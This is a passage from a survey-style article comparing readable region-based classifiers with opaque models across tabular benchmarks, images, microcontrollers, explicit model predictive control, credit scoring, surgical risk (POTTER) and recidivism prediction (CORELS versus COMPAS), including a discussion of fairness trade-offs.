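In TabArena's first results, foundation models led on small tables but could not handle some of the larger ones. They improved quickly. According to Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, it was still sensible in December 2025 to use them only for very small datasets, but they have since replaced boosted trees for many uses.

*Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI Research Team, 2026) reports the TabArena leaderboard of 16 November 2026, which sets the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1000. The foundation models LimiX-2-1016 and Kumo-Tabular led with ratings of 1998 and 1971, and Neuralk-AI's own model, Seldon, was fourth with 1904. In June 2025, when the leaderboard also set the random forest at 1000, the highest rating was 1569.

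If the EBM still has a rating near 1290, the leader would beat it in about 98% of comparisons. The leader would beat a LightGBM rated 1532 in about 94%. These percentages are rough because they combine ratings from two dates and the formula is least reliable for very wide rating gaps. Still, the accuracy a lender gives up by choosing a readable model over the best available one has clearly grown since 2025, even though the readable model hasn't become worse.

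The size of the loss in percentage points is less certain, because a rating doesn't measure how large each win is. On noisy tables, even the best possible model may be only slightly better than an EBM. Readable formulas can also gain some of a foundation model's accuracy, as in TICL³, but only by using that opaque model to select the neighbourhood.

A foundation model that leads on real tables may still fail to learn patterns that a readable model can express. The Neuralk-AI team built artificial tests to find such weaknesses. In one, which extends exclusive-or to eight yes-or-no features, the class depends on whether an odd number of them are "yes", and 5% of the labels are flipped. Seldon reached the best possible accuracy of 95.4%, but Kumo-Tabular reached only 67.4% and most of the others between 51% and 63%. A tree with 256 leaves could represent the rule exactly, although a greedy algorithm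 would have no basis for choosing the first split. In another test, the class depends on a single feature and alternates rapidly as that feature increases. A list of thresholds could represent this pattern too, yet TabICLv2 was right 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing. The team designed these tests, and its own models did unusually well on both, so the results are better evidence that such failures exist than of which model is best.

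### Images, text and signals

The comparisons so far use data in which each column has its own meaning. Seet and colleagues point out that the columns of a table have no natural order, so exchanging two of them loses no information, and a model that treats each feature separately can remain competitive. A pixel's meaning, however, depends on its neighbours, and moving a handwritten digit two pixels to the right changes hundreds of values without changing the digit. A region such as "pixel 300 is dark and pixel 412 is light" has an exact boundary, but a person would not recognise it as a reason for the classification.

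In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), Frosst and Hinton compared a soft decision tree with a convolutional network on MNIST. Each split in the tree is soft and oblique, using all the pixels, and each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the ten digits. A tree of depth eight trained on the labels reached at most 94.45% accuracy, while the network reached 99.21%. Training the tree to imitate the network's probabilities raised its accuracy to 96.76%, but it still made about four times as many errors as the network.

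The tree was also hard to read. At that depth it has 255 splits with 785 parameters each, or about 200,000 in total, and one path uses eight sets of 784 pixel weights. A person can display each set as a picture and sometimes see which strokes it responds to, but this gives a less precise understanding than a rule such as "income above 30,000".

Using networks as gates recovers most of the accuracy. On CIFAR-100, PUNN was about a point behind a standard network. But nobody can read the gates. A more promising approach keeps the regions simple and changes the space they divide. A network first converts the image into concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and a simple classifier then uses those concepts to classify the image. If that classifier is linear, its regions are polyhedral, like the ones described earlier, but each axis represents a named concept.

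In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested this on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes that people had labelled. Accuracy was about 76% when they trained the two stages separately and 80% when they trained them together, compared with about 82% for a similar network without the concept stage. Training the stages together improves accuracy but makes the concept scores less trustworthy, because a score such as 0.73 can carry hidden information about the species. A year later, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert built a tree whose splits test whether the image contains a patch similar to a learned example. One tree, with about eight such tests on a path, reached around 82% on the same birds, and five trees together reached around 87%. Image networks have improved since then, so these figures only describe the accuracy lost at the time.

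XNNTAB, which Elhadri and colleagues tested (see the table above), applies a newer version of the idea to tabular data. It trains an ordinary network and then a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns the first one's internal values into a longer list of features, only some of which are active for any input. It then predicts with a linear formula over these features. XNNTAB scored within about a point of the ordinary network on all seven datasets, and beat the single tree by 0.8 points on Adult and 18.6 on gesture phases.

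To interpret a feature, Elhadri and colleagues search for a short rule that describes the examples that activate it strongly. In the spam data, one such rule is that the word "edu" is rare, exclamation marks are common and the message contains a long run of capitals. This rule defines a box in the input space that is easy to understand, but it covers only 42% of the examples that strongly activate the feature. The prediction uses the feature's actual value, not the rule, so the measured accuracy is that of features the rules only partly describe. The amount to read also varies widely, since an average decision involves 3.3 active features on spam, 29 on Adult and 115 on forest cover.

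Text can also suit readable models if it is first converted into counts of words and characters. On the spam data, which take this form, the single tree trails XGBoost by 4.2 points. Signals seem harder, and a single sensor reading, unlike a word count, usually isn't meaningful by itself. The tree loses 19 points on gesture phases, which come from measurements of moving hands, and the heterogeneous mixture described earlier lost seven to nine points to a random forest on Sonar.

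### Where the loss is small, and how good the evidence is

Results on two datasets in the tables match both predictions about noise. Whether someone will default on a credit card depends on much that the lender never records, and on that task the EBM's AUC is 0.784 and LightGBM's is 0.785. One of TabArena's regression tasks is to predict how loud a wing section is in a wind tunnel, which depends closely on a few measured quantities. There the EBM's typical error is 1.94 decibels, compared with 1.45 for LightGBM and 1.07 for the foundation model TabPFNv2. The argument from noise and the argument from interactions both imply this pattern, but these are only two examples, and the datasets differ in other ways too.

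The amount of data also matters. Doohan and colleagues found that networks did better on larger datasets, and in Elhadri and colleagues' comparison, the single tree's second-largest loss to XGBoost was on by far the largest dataset. The type of readable model matters at least as much. Models made of curves and a few pairwise surfaces usually lose less accuracy than short trees. None of the large comparisons covers gated mixtures of simple local models, so their accuracy loss has to be estimated from the smaller studies described earlier, where they roughly matched random forests on some datasets and were clearly less accurate on others, including Wine.

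Many of those studies used test sets too small to detect a loss of practical size. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of cases, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is √(0.1/n) for n test cases, which is three percentage points for the 114 tumours in a typical WDBC test set. Detecting a one-point gap with reasonable confidence takes about 4,000 test cases. A study that found no significant difference on a few hundred cases may therefore have missed a loss large enough to matter to a bank or hospital.

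Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets for a curated benchmark, and only 51 met all their criteria. They removed many because they were too small and others because they were artificial, duplicates, or images in tabular form. At least 16 consisted of handwritten digits or letters. Another 68 met every other criterion but needed to be split by time or group, whereas earlier benchmarks had split them at random. A random split lets a model train on next year's loans and predict last year's, which can make a flexible model look better than it would be in use.

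Authors who test their own methods can produce misleading accuracy gaps in either direction. The paper that introduced IGANN reported that IGANN could beat the EBM. Billa and colleagues found the opposite, and they attribute the earlier result to settings that did not allow the EBM any interactions. Mathias Kraus, one of IGANN's creators, is also an author of the comparison by Kruschel and colleagues. In the XNNTAB comparison, logistic regression scored only 0.358 on car ratings, possibly because of how the categories were turned into numbers. The random forest lost to a single tree on two datasets, so it probably could have performed better.

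TabArena avoids most of these problems, but it gives every model the same fixed table, so it can't measure what Rudin expects people to gain by reading a model and correcting the data. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that constructing better features could change the ranking. The gain from correcting the data may exceed the few points that separate models in these tables, but the same people could also give the corrected data to XGBoost. Settling this would take a study that gives some teams readable models and others opaque ones, lets both improve the data, and compares the final results, which none of the benchmarks here does.

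## Small devices and control systems

A microcontroller is a small, cheap processor with its own memory, built into devices such as thermostats, sensors and medical implants. Classifiers with explicit regions seem well suited to these devices because each prediction needs only the gate and usually one local model. However, a classifier small enough for a microcontroller may still be unreadable, and neural networks have also become very small.

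### What limits a classifier on a microcontroller

A microcontroller's flash memory keeps its contents when the power is off and holds the program and the model's parameters. Its working memory, or RAM, holds the input and intermediate results. The Arduino Uno, a popular hobby board, has 32 KB of flash and 2 KB of RAM, and its processor has no hardware for fractional numbers. Newer systems for machine learning have more memory, and *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) gives 64 to 256 KB as a common memory footprint. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) warns that a model that needs too much RAM can cause silent failures and unstable behaviour.

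The energy used per prediction is the average power multiplied by the time taken. *Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search for Encrypted Traffic Classification on Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025) reports a network that took 115.4 ms and used 28.85 millijoules on one processor, but took 31.43 ms and used 7.86 millijoules on a faster one. Both results correspond to an average power of 0.25 watts, so the faster processor used less energy only because it finished sooner.

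A device may also have a deadline. In *Measure the Deployment, Not Just the Model* (2026), one model had to finish within 100 ms but took 104.81 ms and missed all ten deadlines. Meeting a deadline depends on the worst-case time. A tree's longest path determines that time, while an ordinary network does the same arithmetic for every input.

A classifier that uses less energy doesn't always extend battery life by much. The same paper measured the energy that whole boards used in one second. A Portenta board used 933 mJ in sleep mode and up to 1,046 mJ while computing, so a classifier that needed no energy could save at most 11%. On a Nano 33 BLE, which used 25 mJ in sleep mode and up to 47 mJ while computing, the limit is 47%.

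### Storage and multiplications for a small tree

Suppose a device classifies inputs with 20 features into two classes and stores each parameter in 8 bits, or one byte. An oblique tree of depth four has 15 splits and 16 leaves. Each split needs 20 weights and a constant, and so does the linear model in each leaf, which gives

15 × 21 + 16 × 21 = 651 bytes

Each prediction evaluates four splits and one leaf, which takes 4 × 20 + 20 = 100 multiplications. The table compares this tree with an axis-aligned version and with the network from the earlier parameter count, which has two hidden layers of 32 units.

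| Model | Parameters in bytes | Multiplications per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned tree, linear leaves | 366 | 20 |
| Oblique tree, linear leaves | 651 | 100 |
| Network | 1,794 | 1,728 |

The tree's advantage in speed is more reliable than its advantage in size. Each extra level adds only 20 multiplications to the oblique tree but roughly doubles its storage. At depth six it takes 2,667 bytes, more than the network. Adding classes also increases the tree's storage, because every leaf then needs one linear formula per class. With ten classes, the depth-four tree takes 3,675 bytes and the network takes 2,058, although the tree still needs only 280 multiplications, compared with 1,984 for the network.

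All of these models fit easily in the Uno's flash, so storage alone is no reason to choose a tree for a problem of this size.

### Bonsai and ProtoNN

Models that take inputs with hundreds of features are harder to fit on a small device. Two methods from 2017, Bonsai for trees and ProtoNN for prototypes, first compress the input into a few numbers by multiplying it by a matrix of mostly zeros. Both learn this matrix together with the rest of the model, under a limit on total size.

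Bonsai, which Kumar, Goyal and Varma (2017), in *Resource-efficient Machine Learning in 2 KB RAM for the Internet of Things*, introduced, is a single shallow tree with oblique splits. If Z is the matrix, the prediction is

y(x) = Σₖ (Wₖᵀ Zx) ∘ tanh(σ Vₖᵀ Zx)

where k runs over all the nodes on the input's path, including the leaf. Wₖ and Vₖ are the weights at node k, ∘ multiplies matching entries, and tanh is an S-shaped function between −1 and 1. Nodes near the root contribute to many paths, which saves storage. During training an input follows several paths at once, and the gate gradually hardens until each input follows only one.

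The compressed input Zx may have as few as five entries. The device can compute it while reading the features one at a time, so it never has to hold the whole input. This matters for an eye-movement dataset whose 8,192 features would not fit in the Uno's RAM even at one byte each.

Kumar and colleagues ran Bonsai on an Arduino Uno. The table shows accuracy on seven two-class tasks. Bonsai took at most 0.5 KB, the linear classifier and the pruned network (one with most of its weights removed) took at most 2 KB each, and the full network took between 314 KB and 6.4 MB.

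| Data | Bonsai | Linear | Pruned network | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 88.8% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 90.3% |
| Whale calls | 60.9% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 52.3% |
| Characters in photographs | 74.7% | 51.1% | 63.9% | 72.5% |
| Wearable sensors | 95.7% | 87.6% | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 73.1% | 69.1% | 67.0% | 75.9% |
| Digits (USPS) | 94.4% | 83.1% | 88.7% | 95.9% |
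| Digits (MNIST) | 94.3% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 98.3% |

Bonsai took 2.9 to 10.8 ms per prediction, and the pruned network took 8.9 to 15.5 ms. Sending the input to a server that ran a large boosted-tree model used 47 to 497 times as much energy as running Bonsai.

The comparison favours Bonsai because this version stored each number in one byte, while its rivals used four. A linear classifier for MNIST has 784 weights, which take 3.1 KB at four bytes each, so the one in the table must have left some out. All of them would have fitted at one byte each. But an unoptimised Bonsai with four-byte numbers was about as accurate as the optimised one and beat both small rivals on every task, so number format doesn't explain the whole gap.

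ProtoNN, by Gupta, Suggala and colleagues (2017), in *ProtoNN*, stores a few prototypes bⱼ in the compressed space. A related patent application, Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Resource-Efficient Machine Learning*, gives the class scores as

s(x) = Σⱼ zⱼ exp(−γ² ‖Wx − bⱼ‖²)

Here W is the compressing matrix, zⱼ contains prototype j's score for each class, and γ sets how quickly a prototype's influence fades with distance. ProtoNN reached 95.88% accuracy on the ten-class version of MNIST with 64 KB, and Bonsai reached 97.01% with 84 KB.

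Bonsai and ProtoNN models are small, but their regions are still hard to read. Because θ·Zx equals (Zᵀθ)·x, each Bonsai split is a hyperplane in the original input space, and a person could work out its weight on each feature. But most of the features in these tests were pixels or sensor readings, and each prediction sums a product of two formulas from every node on the path. ProtoNN's prototypes are points in the compressed space, so they don't correspond to examples a person could look at, and all of them contribute to every prediction.

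The accuracy of these methods also depends heavily on the task. *Quantitative Analysis of Image Classification Techniques for Memory-Constrained Devices* (Müksch, Olausson et al., 2020) tested them on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. A small convolutional network, which applies the same few weights across the whole image, reached 60.4% with 5.4 KB. Bonsai reached 14.9% with 7.9 KB and 37.7% with 94.5 KB. ProtoNN reached only 14.7%, even with 791 KB, which suggests its training failed. The paper also cites a convolutional network from 2019 that reached 99.15% on ten-class MNIST within 2 KB of memory, so by then both methods had lost their advantage on digits too.

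### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on trees for microcontrollers mostly concerns ensembles. In *Boosted Trees on a Diet*, Herrmann, Stenkamp and colleagues (2025) penalise a boosted ensemble for each new feature or threshold and store shared values only once. On the forest-cover data, their ensemble reached 69% accuracy with 2 KB, while LightGBM needed 16 KB, or 8 KB with reduced precision. Herrmann and colleagues expect the compact format to have a negligible effect on time and energy per prediction, because decoding it adds only a few simple operations.

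On the same data, the strongest threshold penalty reduced the number of distinct thresholds and leaf values from 1,323 to 18 and lowered accuracy by about 6%. The smaller set of values doesn't necessarily make the model easier for a person to follow, because many trees can reuse the same values and the computation can still be long.

Tree ensembles can use far less energy than deep networks. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensors, measured an average of 0.15 mJ per prediction for random forests on a microcontroller and 181 mJ for a deep network. The ratio of about 1,200 is approximate because each average covers only the datasets with an energy reading. A forest is not a readable model, though any one of its trees would use even less energy.

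In *Empowering IoT Security*, Ieropoulos, Anthi and colleagues (2026) built detectors of network attacks for the ESP32, a common Wi-Fi microcontroller. A single decision tree detected attacks with 99% accuracy and a neural network with 96%, but the tree needed more computing resources and the network used memory more efficiently. They describe the work as a feasibility study, so it doesn't show that trees are generally better at this task.

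Compressed networks can now be as small as Bonsai. *Ultra-Compact CNN Architectures for Tropical Bird Audio Detection on Microcontrollers* (2026) describes a network that uses 5.09 KB of flash and takes 21 ms per prediction on a Portenta H7. Converting the sound into features takes another 32 ms, so even an instant classifier would cut the total time by less than half. Storage is a poor guide to speed, since a larger network in the same family uses 6.5 times as much flash but takes 19 times as long.

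### Control laws computed in advance

Explicit regions have a clearer advantage in control systems. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller measures the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and plans the best sequence of commands for the next few steps within stated limits. It carries out the first command, then measures and plans again. Each plan requires solving an optimisation problem, which may take too long on a small processor.

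Explicit MPC solves the problem for every possible state before the device is in use. With linear dynamics, linear limits and a suitable quadratic cost, a classical theorem restated in *Explicit Model Predictive Control with Quantum Encryption* (2026) guarantees that the best command has the form

u = Kᵢx + bᵢ

within each of a finite number of polyhedral regions. This is a hard partition with linear local models, except that the output is a command instead of a class.

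For example, suppose that a command u changes a position x to x + u, that u must lie between −1 and 1, and that the controller plans one step ahead by minimising (x + u)² + u². Without the limits, setting the derivative to zero gives u = −x/2. The limits apply when x is more than 2 from zero, so the full control law is

u = 1 if x < −2

u = −x/2 if −2 ≤ x ≤ 2

u = −1 if x > 2

The form is linear because the optimum satisfies linear equations for any given set of limits it reaches. A different set of limits gives different equations and therefore a different region.

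This controller is easy to verify. In the middle region, each step halves the distance to zero. In the outer regions, each step brings the position one unit closer without passing zero. The position therefore approaches zero from any starting point. If an outside disturbance also moves the position by up to 0.5 per step, a position between −5 and 5 will stay in that range, because a position of 5 moves to at most 4.5. With more dimensions, linear programs can check each region in the same way as for the loan model. These proofs assume that the equations describe the real machine correctly.

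The lookup time is also predictable. *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) uses a binary tree to find the region, and the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of regions. The depth of the tree bounds the running time, and the number of distinct control laws determines how much memory those laws need.

The main obstacle is the number of regions. Each command can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, so a plan of N steps with m commands per step has up to 3^(mN) combinations. Over ten steps, one command gives at most 59,049 combinations and two give at most about 3.5 billion. Many combinations never occur, but limits on the state can add more. *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (Mihai, Stoican and colleagues, 2025) notes that the work of listing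 the regions grows exponentially with both the number of state variables and the length of the plan. *Explicit Distributed MPC* (2026) reports exponential growth in simulations that linked two to five subsystems with two state variables each.

Storage grows with the number of regions. A machine with six state variables and three commands needs 21 numbers per region, so 10,000 different control laws take 840 KB at four bytes per number, not counting the region boundaries. A computer can still check each law, though there are too many for a person to read.

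### A small network with built-in explanations

SEA-Net (Rehman and Mondal, 2026) shows that a model can be small and explain its own predictions without dividing the input space into explicit regions. It classifies time series, such as heartbeat recordings. A convolutional network computes a score for each class at every time step, and the model averages only the highest scores for each class to make its prediction. A user can therefore see which time steps the prediction depended on.

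SEA-Net has 41,324 parameters, compared with 423,707 for MILLET, an earlier network with similar explanations. Removing the explanations from MILLET would save only 1,041 parameters, so they account for little of its size. SEA-Net's average accuracy on 85 standard datasets was 81.0%, 1.8 points below MILLET trained with the same budget and 3.5 points below MILLET's published result. On artificial web-traffic data with known relevant moments, SEA-Net was more accurate than MILLET and ranked those moments better. Rehman and Mondal also used these data to design SEA-Net, so this result may be optimistic.

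These explanations show when something important happened but not why it counted towards a class, because an opaque network computes the scores, so they are less complete than a path through a small tree.

Rehman and Mondal did not run SEA-Net on a microcontroller or reduce the precision of its parameters. The parameters would take 41 KB at one byte each, but for a series of 1,008 steps, the output of a single layer with 64 values per step would take 65 KB at the same precision. The network's peak working memory is higher than MILLET's, so a device with enough flash to store the parameters might not have enough RAM to run the network.

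### Where region-based models are enough

The strongest evidence for region-based models on microcontrollers comes from two-class sensor tasks with a strict memory limit. Bonsai ran on a real Arduino Uno and was more accurate than the full network on wearable-sensor data. On colour photographs with ten classes, small convolutional networks are clearly better. For attack detection, one feasibility study supports using a tree if the device has room for it. Explicit MPC suits machines with few state variables and short planning horizons, where a guaranteed response time and a proof of safe behaviour matter more than a short list of rules.

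The evidence for using readable models on small devices is mostly parameter counts. Bonsai and ProtoNN have been measured in kilobytes, but they are hard to read. Aldroubi's four-parameter gate and the gated mixtures of simple local models are easier to read, but the studies described here report no microcontroller measurements for them. Prasanth and Sharma timed their classifier only on a laptop. The calculation above shows that a shallow tree with meaningful features would almost certainly fit and run quickly, but whether it would be accurate enough depends on the task. On a device with hundreds of kilobytes to spare, a compressed network would probably fit too, so a developer would need a reason other than size to choose the tree.

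## Credit, medicine and criminal justice

Banks, hospitals and courts have more than enough computer memory, so the case for using a readable classifier there depends on how accurate it is and what people can do with its explanations.

### Credit: the FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO released 10,459 anonymised applications for home equity credit lines and invited researchers to predict repayment and explain their predictions. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) describes credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000 and 23 features for each applicant. A "bad" outcome meant falling at least 90 days behind at least once within two years. According to *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), 52.2% of the outcomes were bad, which is also the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts a bad outcome.

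Researchers at IBM entered a model with only two rules, each with three conditions, which counts an applicant as a good risk if either rule holds. *TED* (2018), which calls this the winning entry, gives one of the rules: at least 23 satisfactory accounts, an external risk estimate of at least 70, and revolving balances (such as credit-card debt) of at most 63% of their limits. The model was right 72% of the time, and *AI Explainability 360* (2021) puts the best accuracy of any model at around 74%. The two rules achieved about nine tenths of the best model's improvement over always guessing the same outcome. The two-point gap amounts to about 200 more mistakes on 10,459 applicants. The cost to a lender depends on whether these mistakes are loans that go bad or good customers turned away.

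Other results on these data show even smaller losses. A team at Duke University concluded in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) that good performance did not seem to require a black box. Its later paper, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), reports no loss of accuracy with an interpretable model, and notes that the vast majority of entrants had built opaque models and explained them afterwards. In the CALM tests described earlier, a GAM and a CALM did slightly better than XGBoost on these data. A limitation of all these figures is that the models learn only from people who received credit, because nobody can observe how a refused applicant would have repaid.

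The IBM rule is also less transparent than it looks. The external risk estimate resembles a credit score, so telling an applicant that it was below 70 doesn't explain how someone else calculated it. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) removed this feature because it made the explanations more opaque. A new pair of rules was right 71% of the time, about one percentage point less than the original, and seven short explanations covered every possible refusal.

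Transparency affected the judging. FICO showed data scientists explanations without the model's predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict. Their accuracy made up 70% of an entry's score and their speed 30%, which suits two short rules well. The exercise measured whether experts could simulate the model, and it provides no evidence that borrowers were better off.

Another of FICO's conditions is that the predicted risk should move in only one direction as certain features change, so that, for example, a more recent missed payment never improves an applicant's chances. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) points out that a counterfactual can reveal a violation of this condition and give the applicant grounds to contest the decision. With a short list of rules, the lender can check for such violations before it refuses anyone.

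### Medicine: the POTTER calculator

POTTER (Predictive OpTimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) is a phone app that estimates a patient's risk of death and complications after an emergency operation. Thousands of surgeons have downloaded it, according to *The use of POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) calculator* (Ribeiro, Smaniotto and colleagues, 2023). Bertsimas and Dunn, who had worked on optimal classification trees, developed the app with Velmahos and Kaafarani.

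*Surgical Risk Is Not Linear* (2018) describes POTTER, an app that estimates surgical risk using decision trees fitted to the records of 382,960 patients. The app asks one question at a time, and each answer determines the next question. It needs between 4 and 11 answers to estimate the risk of death. On records from a later year, POTTER's AUC (often called the c-statistic in medical papers) for death was 0.916, compared with 0.898 for the best of three older risk scores.

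A short path doesn't make the whole tree easy to understand. Twick, Zahavi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models*, say that POTTER's trees have hundreds of decision nodes and depths in the dozens, which makes it hard to see how they produce a risk score. Trees this deep can still stay within a limit of 11 questions because they can test the same answer, such as the patient's age, several times.

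There is little evidence on how POTTER compares with an opaque model. Twick and colleagues, some of whom work for a surgical-software company, say without giving figures that random forests outperform optimal trees. *Prediction of Mortality in Surgical Intensive Care Unit Patients* reports an AUC of 0.80 for a neural network and 0.75 for a decision tree. A gap of that size would matter, but the study tested a different tree on a different group of patients.

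POTTER has had more external testing than most such models. Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting decision making in acute care surgery*, reviewed 52 studies of machine-learning models and found that only five tested a model externally after developing it. The American College of Surgeons' *POTTER Risk Calculator Is Accurate and User-Friendly for EGS Laparotomy Patients* (2024) summarises a study of 361 patients who had emergency abdominal surgery at two academic hospitals, in which POTTER's AUC for death was 0.90. Ribeiro and colleagues found an AUC of 0.887 among 194 patients at a Brazilian hospital, but only 20 of them died, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 0.98. Among patients over 65, Maurer, Chetlur and colleagues (2023) found an AUC of 0.80 overall and only 0.71 for those aged 85 or older.

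Two studies compared POTTER with surgeons. In *Artificial intelligence versus surgeon gestalt in predicting risk of emergency general surgery* (El Moheb, Gebran and colleagues, 2023), 30 surgeons read descriptions of 150 real patients. Half of the surgeons, chosen at random, used POTTER before making their predictions. The table shows the AUC for each outcome.

| Outcome | Surgeons alone | Surgeons with POTTER | POTTER alone |
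|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.841 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Ventilator dependence | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.928 |
| Bleeding | 0.735 | 0.811 | 0.832 |
| Pneumonia | 0.753 | 0.803 | 0.837 |
| Septic shock | 0.820 | 0.712 | 0.816 |

POTTER helped surgeons predict death, bleeding and pneumonia. It made no difference for ventilator dependence, although its own predictions were far better than the surgeons', and surgeons who used it predicted septic shock much less accurately than those who didn't. Surgeons who used it would have been more accurate on every outcome if they had copied its predictions. The study can't show whether the tree's transparency helped or hurt, because no group received the same predictions from an opaque calculator.

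The surgeons in that study worked only from written descriptions, and POTTER's developer Kaafarani was a co-author. Huckaby, Dadashzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of Risk Estimation for Surgeons Versus Risk Calculators*, asked surgeons in Pittsburgh to estimate the risks for 150 of their own patients just before operating. For death, the surgeons' AUC was 0.843 and POTTER's was 0.848, so POTTER's advantage almost disappeared. For kidney failure, the surgeons did better, at 0.801 against 0.722. A surgeon who has examined the patient may know things that aren't among the app's inputs.

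Huckaby and colleagues also report that POTTER underestimated the risk of death, because 15% of the patients died while its median estimate was 4.8%. Comparing the death rate with the median estimate, rather than the average, exaggerates the problem. If nine patients have a 2% risk of death and a tenth has an 82% risk, correct estimates have a median of 2% but an average of 10%.

It is unclear whether any of this changes treatment. For *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators* (2025), Rosen, Bader and colleagues interviewed 20 surgeons in one health system about risk calculators in general. Many said they didn't need one when the patient would die without surgery, and some used the numbers mainly to persuade patients to accept a decision the surgeons had already made. They also complained about the time a calculator takes and doubted that it included everything relevant.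 In the survey *Attitudes about use of preoperative risk assessment tools*, 20.8% of surgeons used online calculators most or all of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues say that researchers still need to study how POTTER affects patients' outcomes.

### Criminal justice: CORELS and COMPAS

COMPAS is a proprietary system that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. US courts have used its scores, although defendants cannot inspect the formula. The CORELS algorithm learns a rule list, a series of if-then rules in which the first one that applies determines the prediction. Like the optimal trees described earlier, the list comes with a proof that no other allowed list scores better on the training data.

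Rudin gives an example of a CORELS list learned from records that the news organisation ProPublica had published. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is

1. a man aged 18 to 20, or otherwise
2. aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or otherwise
3. someone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares its rule lists with COMPAS on ten test sets. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Results varied by almost two points between test sets, so the two methods were about equally accurate. More flexible models are not clearly more accurate. In the CALM tests on COMPAS data, XGBoost was about as accurate as these lists, and a GAM was about two points better.

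This result weakens any argument that accurate prediction requires secrecy. A defendant can check a list like this against their own record and point out a mistake in the number of priors, which is much harder to do with a secret formula. But this doesn't mean that a court should use either method.

Both methods are wrong about a third of the time. The comparison also counted every COMPAS score of 5 or more, on a ten-level scale, as a prediction of reoffending, so it ignores any useful difference between a 5 and a 10. The records contain arrests, not offences, so if the police arrest people more readily in one neighbourhood than in another, both methods can appear accurate while repeating that difference.

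CORELS and COMPAS both had a much higher false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders predicted to reoffend) for black defendants than for white ones. Reading the rules makes this disparity easier to investigate but doesn't remove it.

Some of the difference can be unavoidable. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B will be arrested again. In each group, a classifier flags 60% of the people who will be arrested again, and 60% of everyone it flags is arrested again.

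| Group | Arrested again | Flagged | Flagged but not arrested | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| B | 300 | 300 | 120 | 17% |

A flag indicates the same risk in both groups, but people in group A who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B. Making the false positive rates equal would mean giving up one of the other two equalities. Someone has to decide which equality matters most, and overall accuracy doesn't help with that choice.

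Garouani and colleagues write that interpretable AI shows how a model made a choice but not why its criteria were reasonable. For example, the first CORELS rule flags an 18-year-old man with no prior offences but not a woman of the same age and record. Anyone can see this, which is an advantage over COMPAS, but a court would still have to decide whether treating people differently because of their age and sex is acceptable.

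### Problems that regions create

Every yes-or-no decision has a boundary, but a gate adds boundaries where the rule itself changes. Under the CORELS list, a 20-year-old man with no prior offences is predicted to reoffend until his 21st birthday, when the prediction changes even if his behaviour stays the same. The loan example has the same kind of jump when an applicant's credit history reaches three years.

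A soft gate removes the jump in probability but makes decisions near the boundary harder to explain. Another remedy is to require neighbouring local models to give the same output along their shared boundary, as the formulas in a ReLU network do. This limits how well each model can fit its own region, and it would be a mistake where the risk does change suddenly. A lender can also have a person review applicants near a boundary whenever the two rules give different decisions. This takes staff time, and applicants just inside and just outside the review zone are still treated differently.

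Regions with little data can also give unreliable risk estimates. Suppose a region contains 40 surgical patients and none of them died. The natural estimate of the risk is zero, but a true risk as high as 7% would still produce no deaths in 40 patients about one time in twenty. The path to this region is as easy to read as the path to one with 40,000 patients, so it doesn't show that the estimate is less reliable. The classifier can still perform well on average in testing, because few test cases fall in the region.

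Setting a minimum size for regions is a simple remedy. *A novel risk classification system for 30-day mortality in children undergoing surgery* required at least 40 cases in each final group and at least 80 before splitting a group further. The best tree was three levels deep. Merging leaves with similar death rates then produced five risk groups, with death rates ranging from below 1% to 38.6%. This approach loses detail, since 95.5% of the children ended up in the lowest-risk group.

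A developer who wants to keep small regions can pull each local model towards a model fitted to all the data. This makes the local estimates steadier but can erase a real difference between a region and the rest of the population. The developer can also, with little effort, show the number of training cases and a margin of error beside each prediction, but this helps only if the user is willing to disregard predictions based on too little data.

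A gate can also separate protected groups without using group membership as an input. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of a city. The gate splits applicants by postcode, and the lender accepts debts of up to 20% of income in the north and up to 50% in the south. Among applicants with debts of 30% of income, the lender refuses 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Each rule might still predict repayment well in its own region.

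If a split tests only postcode, an auditor can spot the problem at once. An oblique split with 20 weights could separate the groups almost as well without any single feature looking suspicious. Removing postcode may therefore achieve little if rent, occupation and shopping habits still reveal where a person lives. Using the same local model on both sides of the gate removes the difference in rules but may reduce accuracy, including for the disadvantaged group if debt predicts repayment differently in that group.

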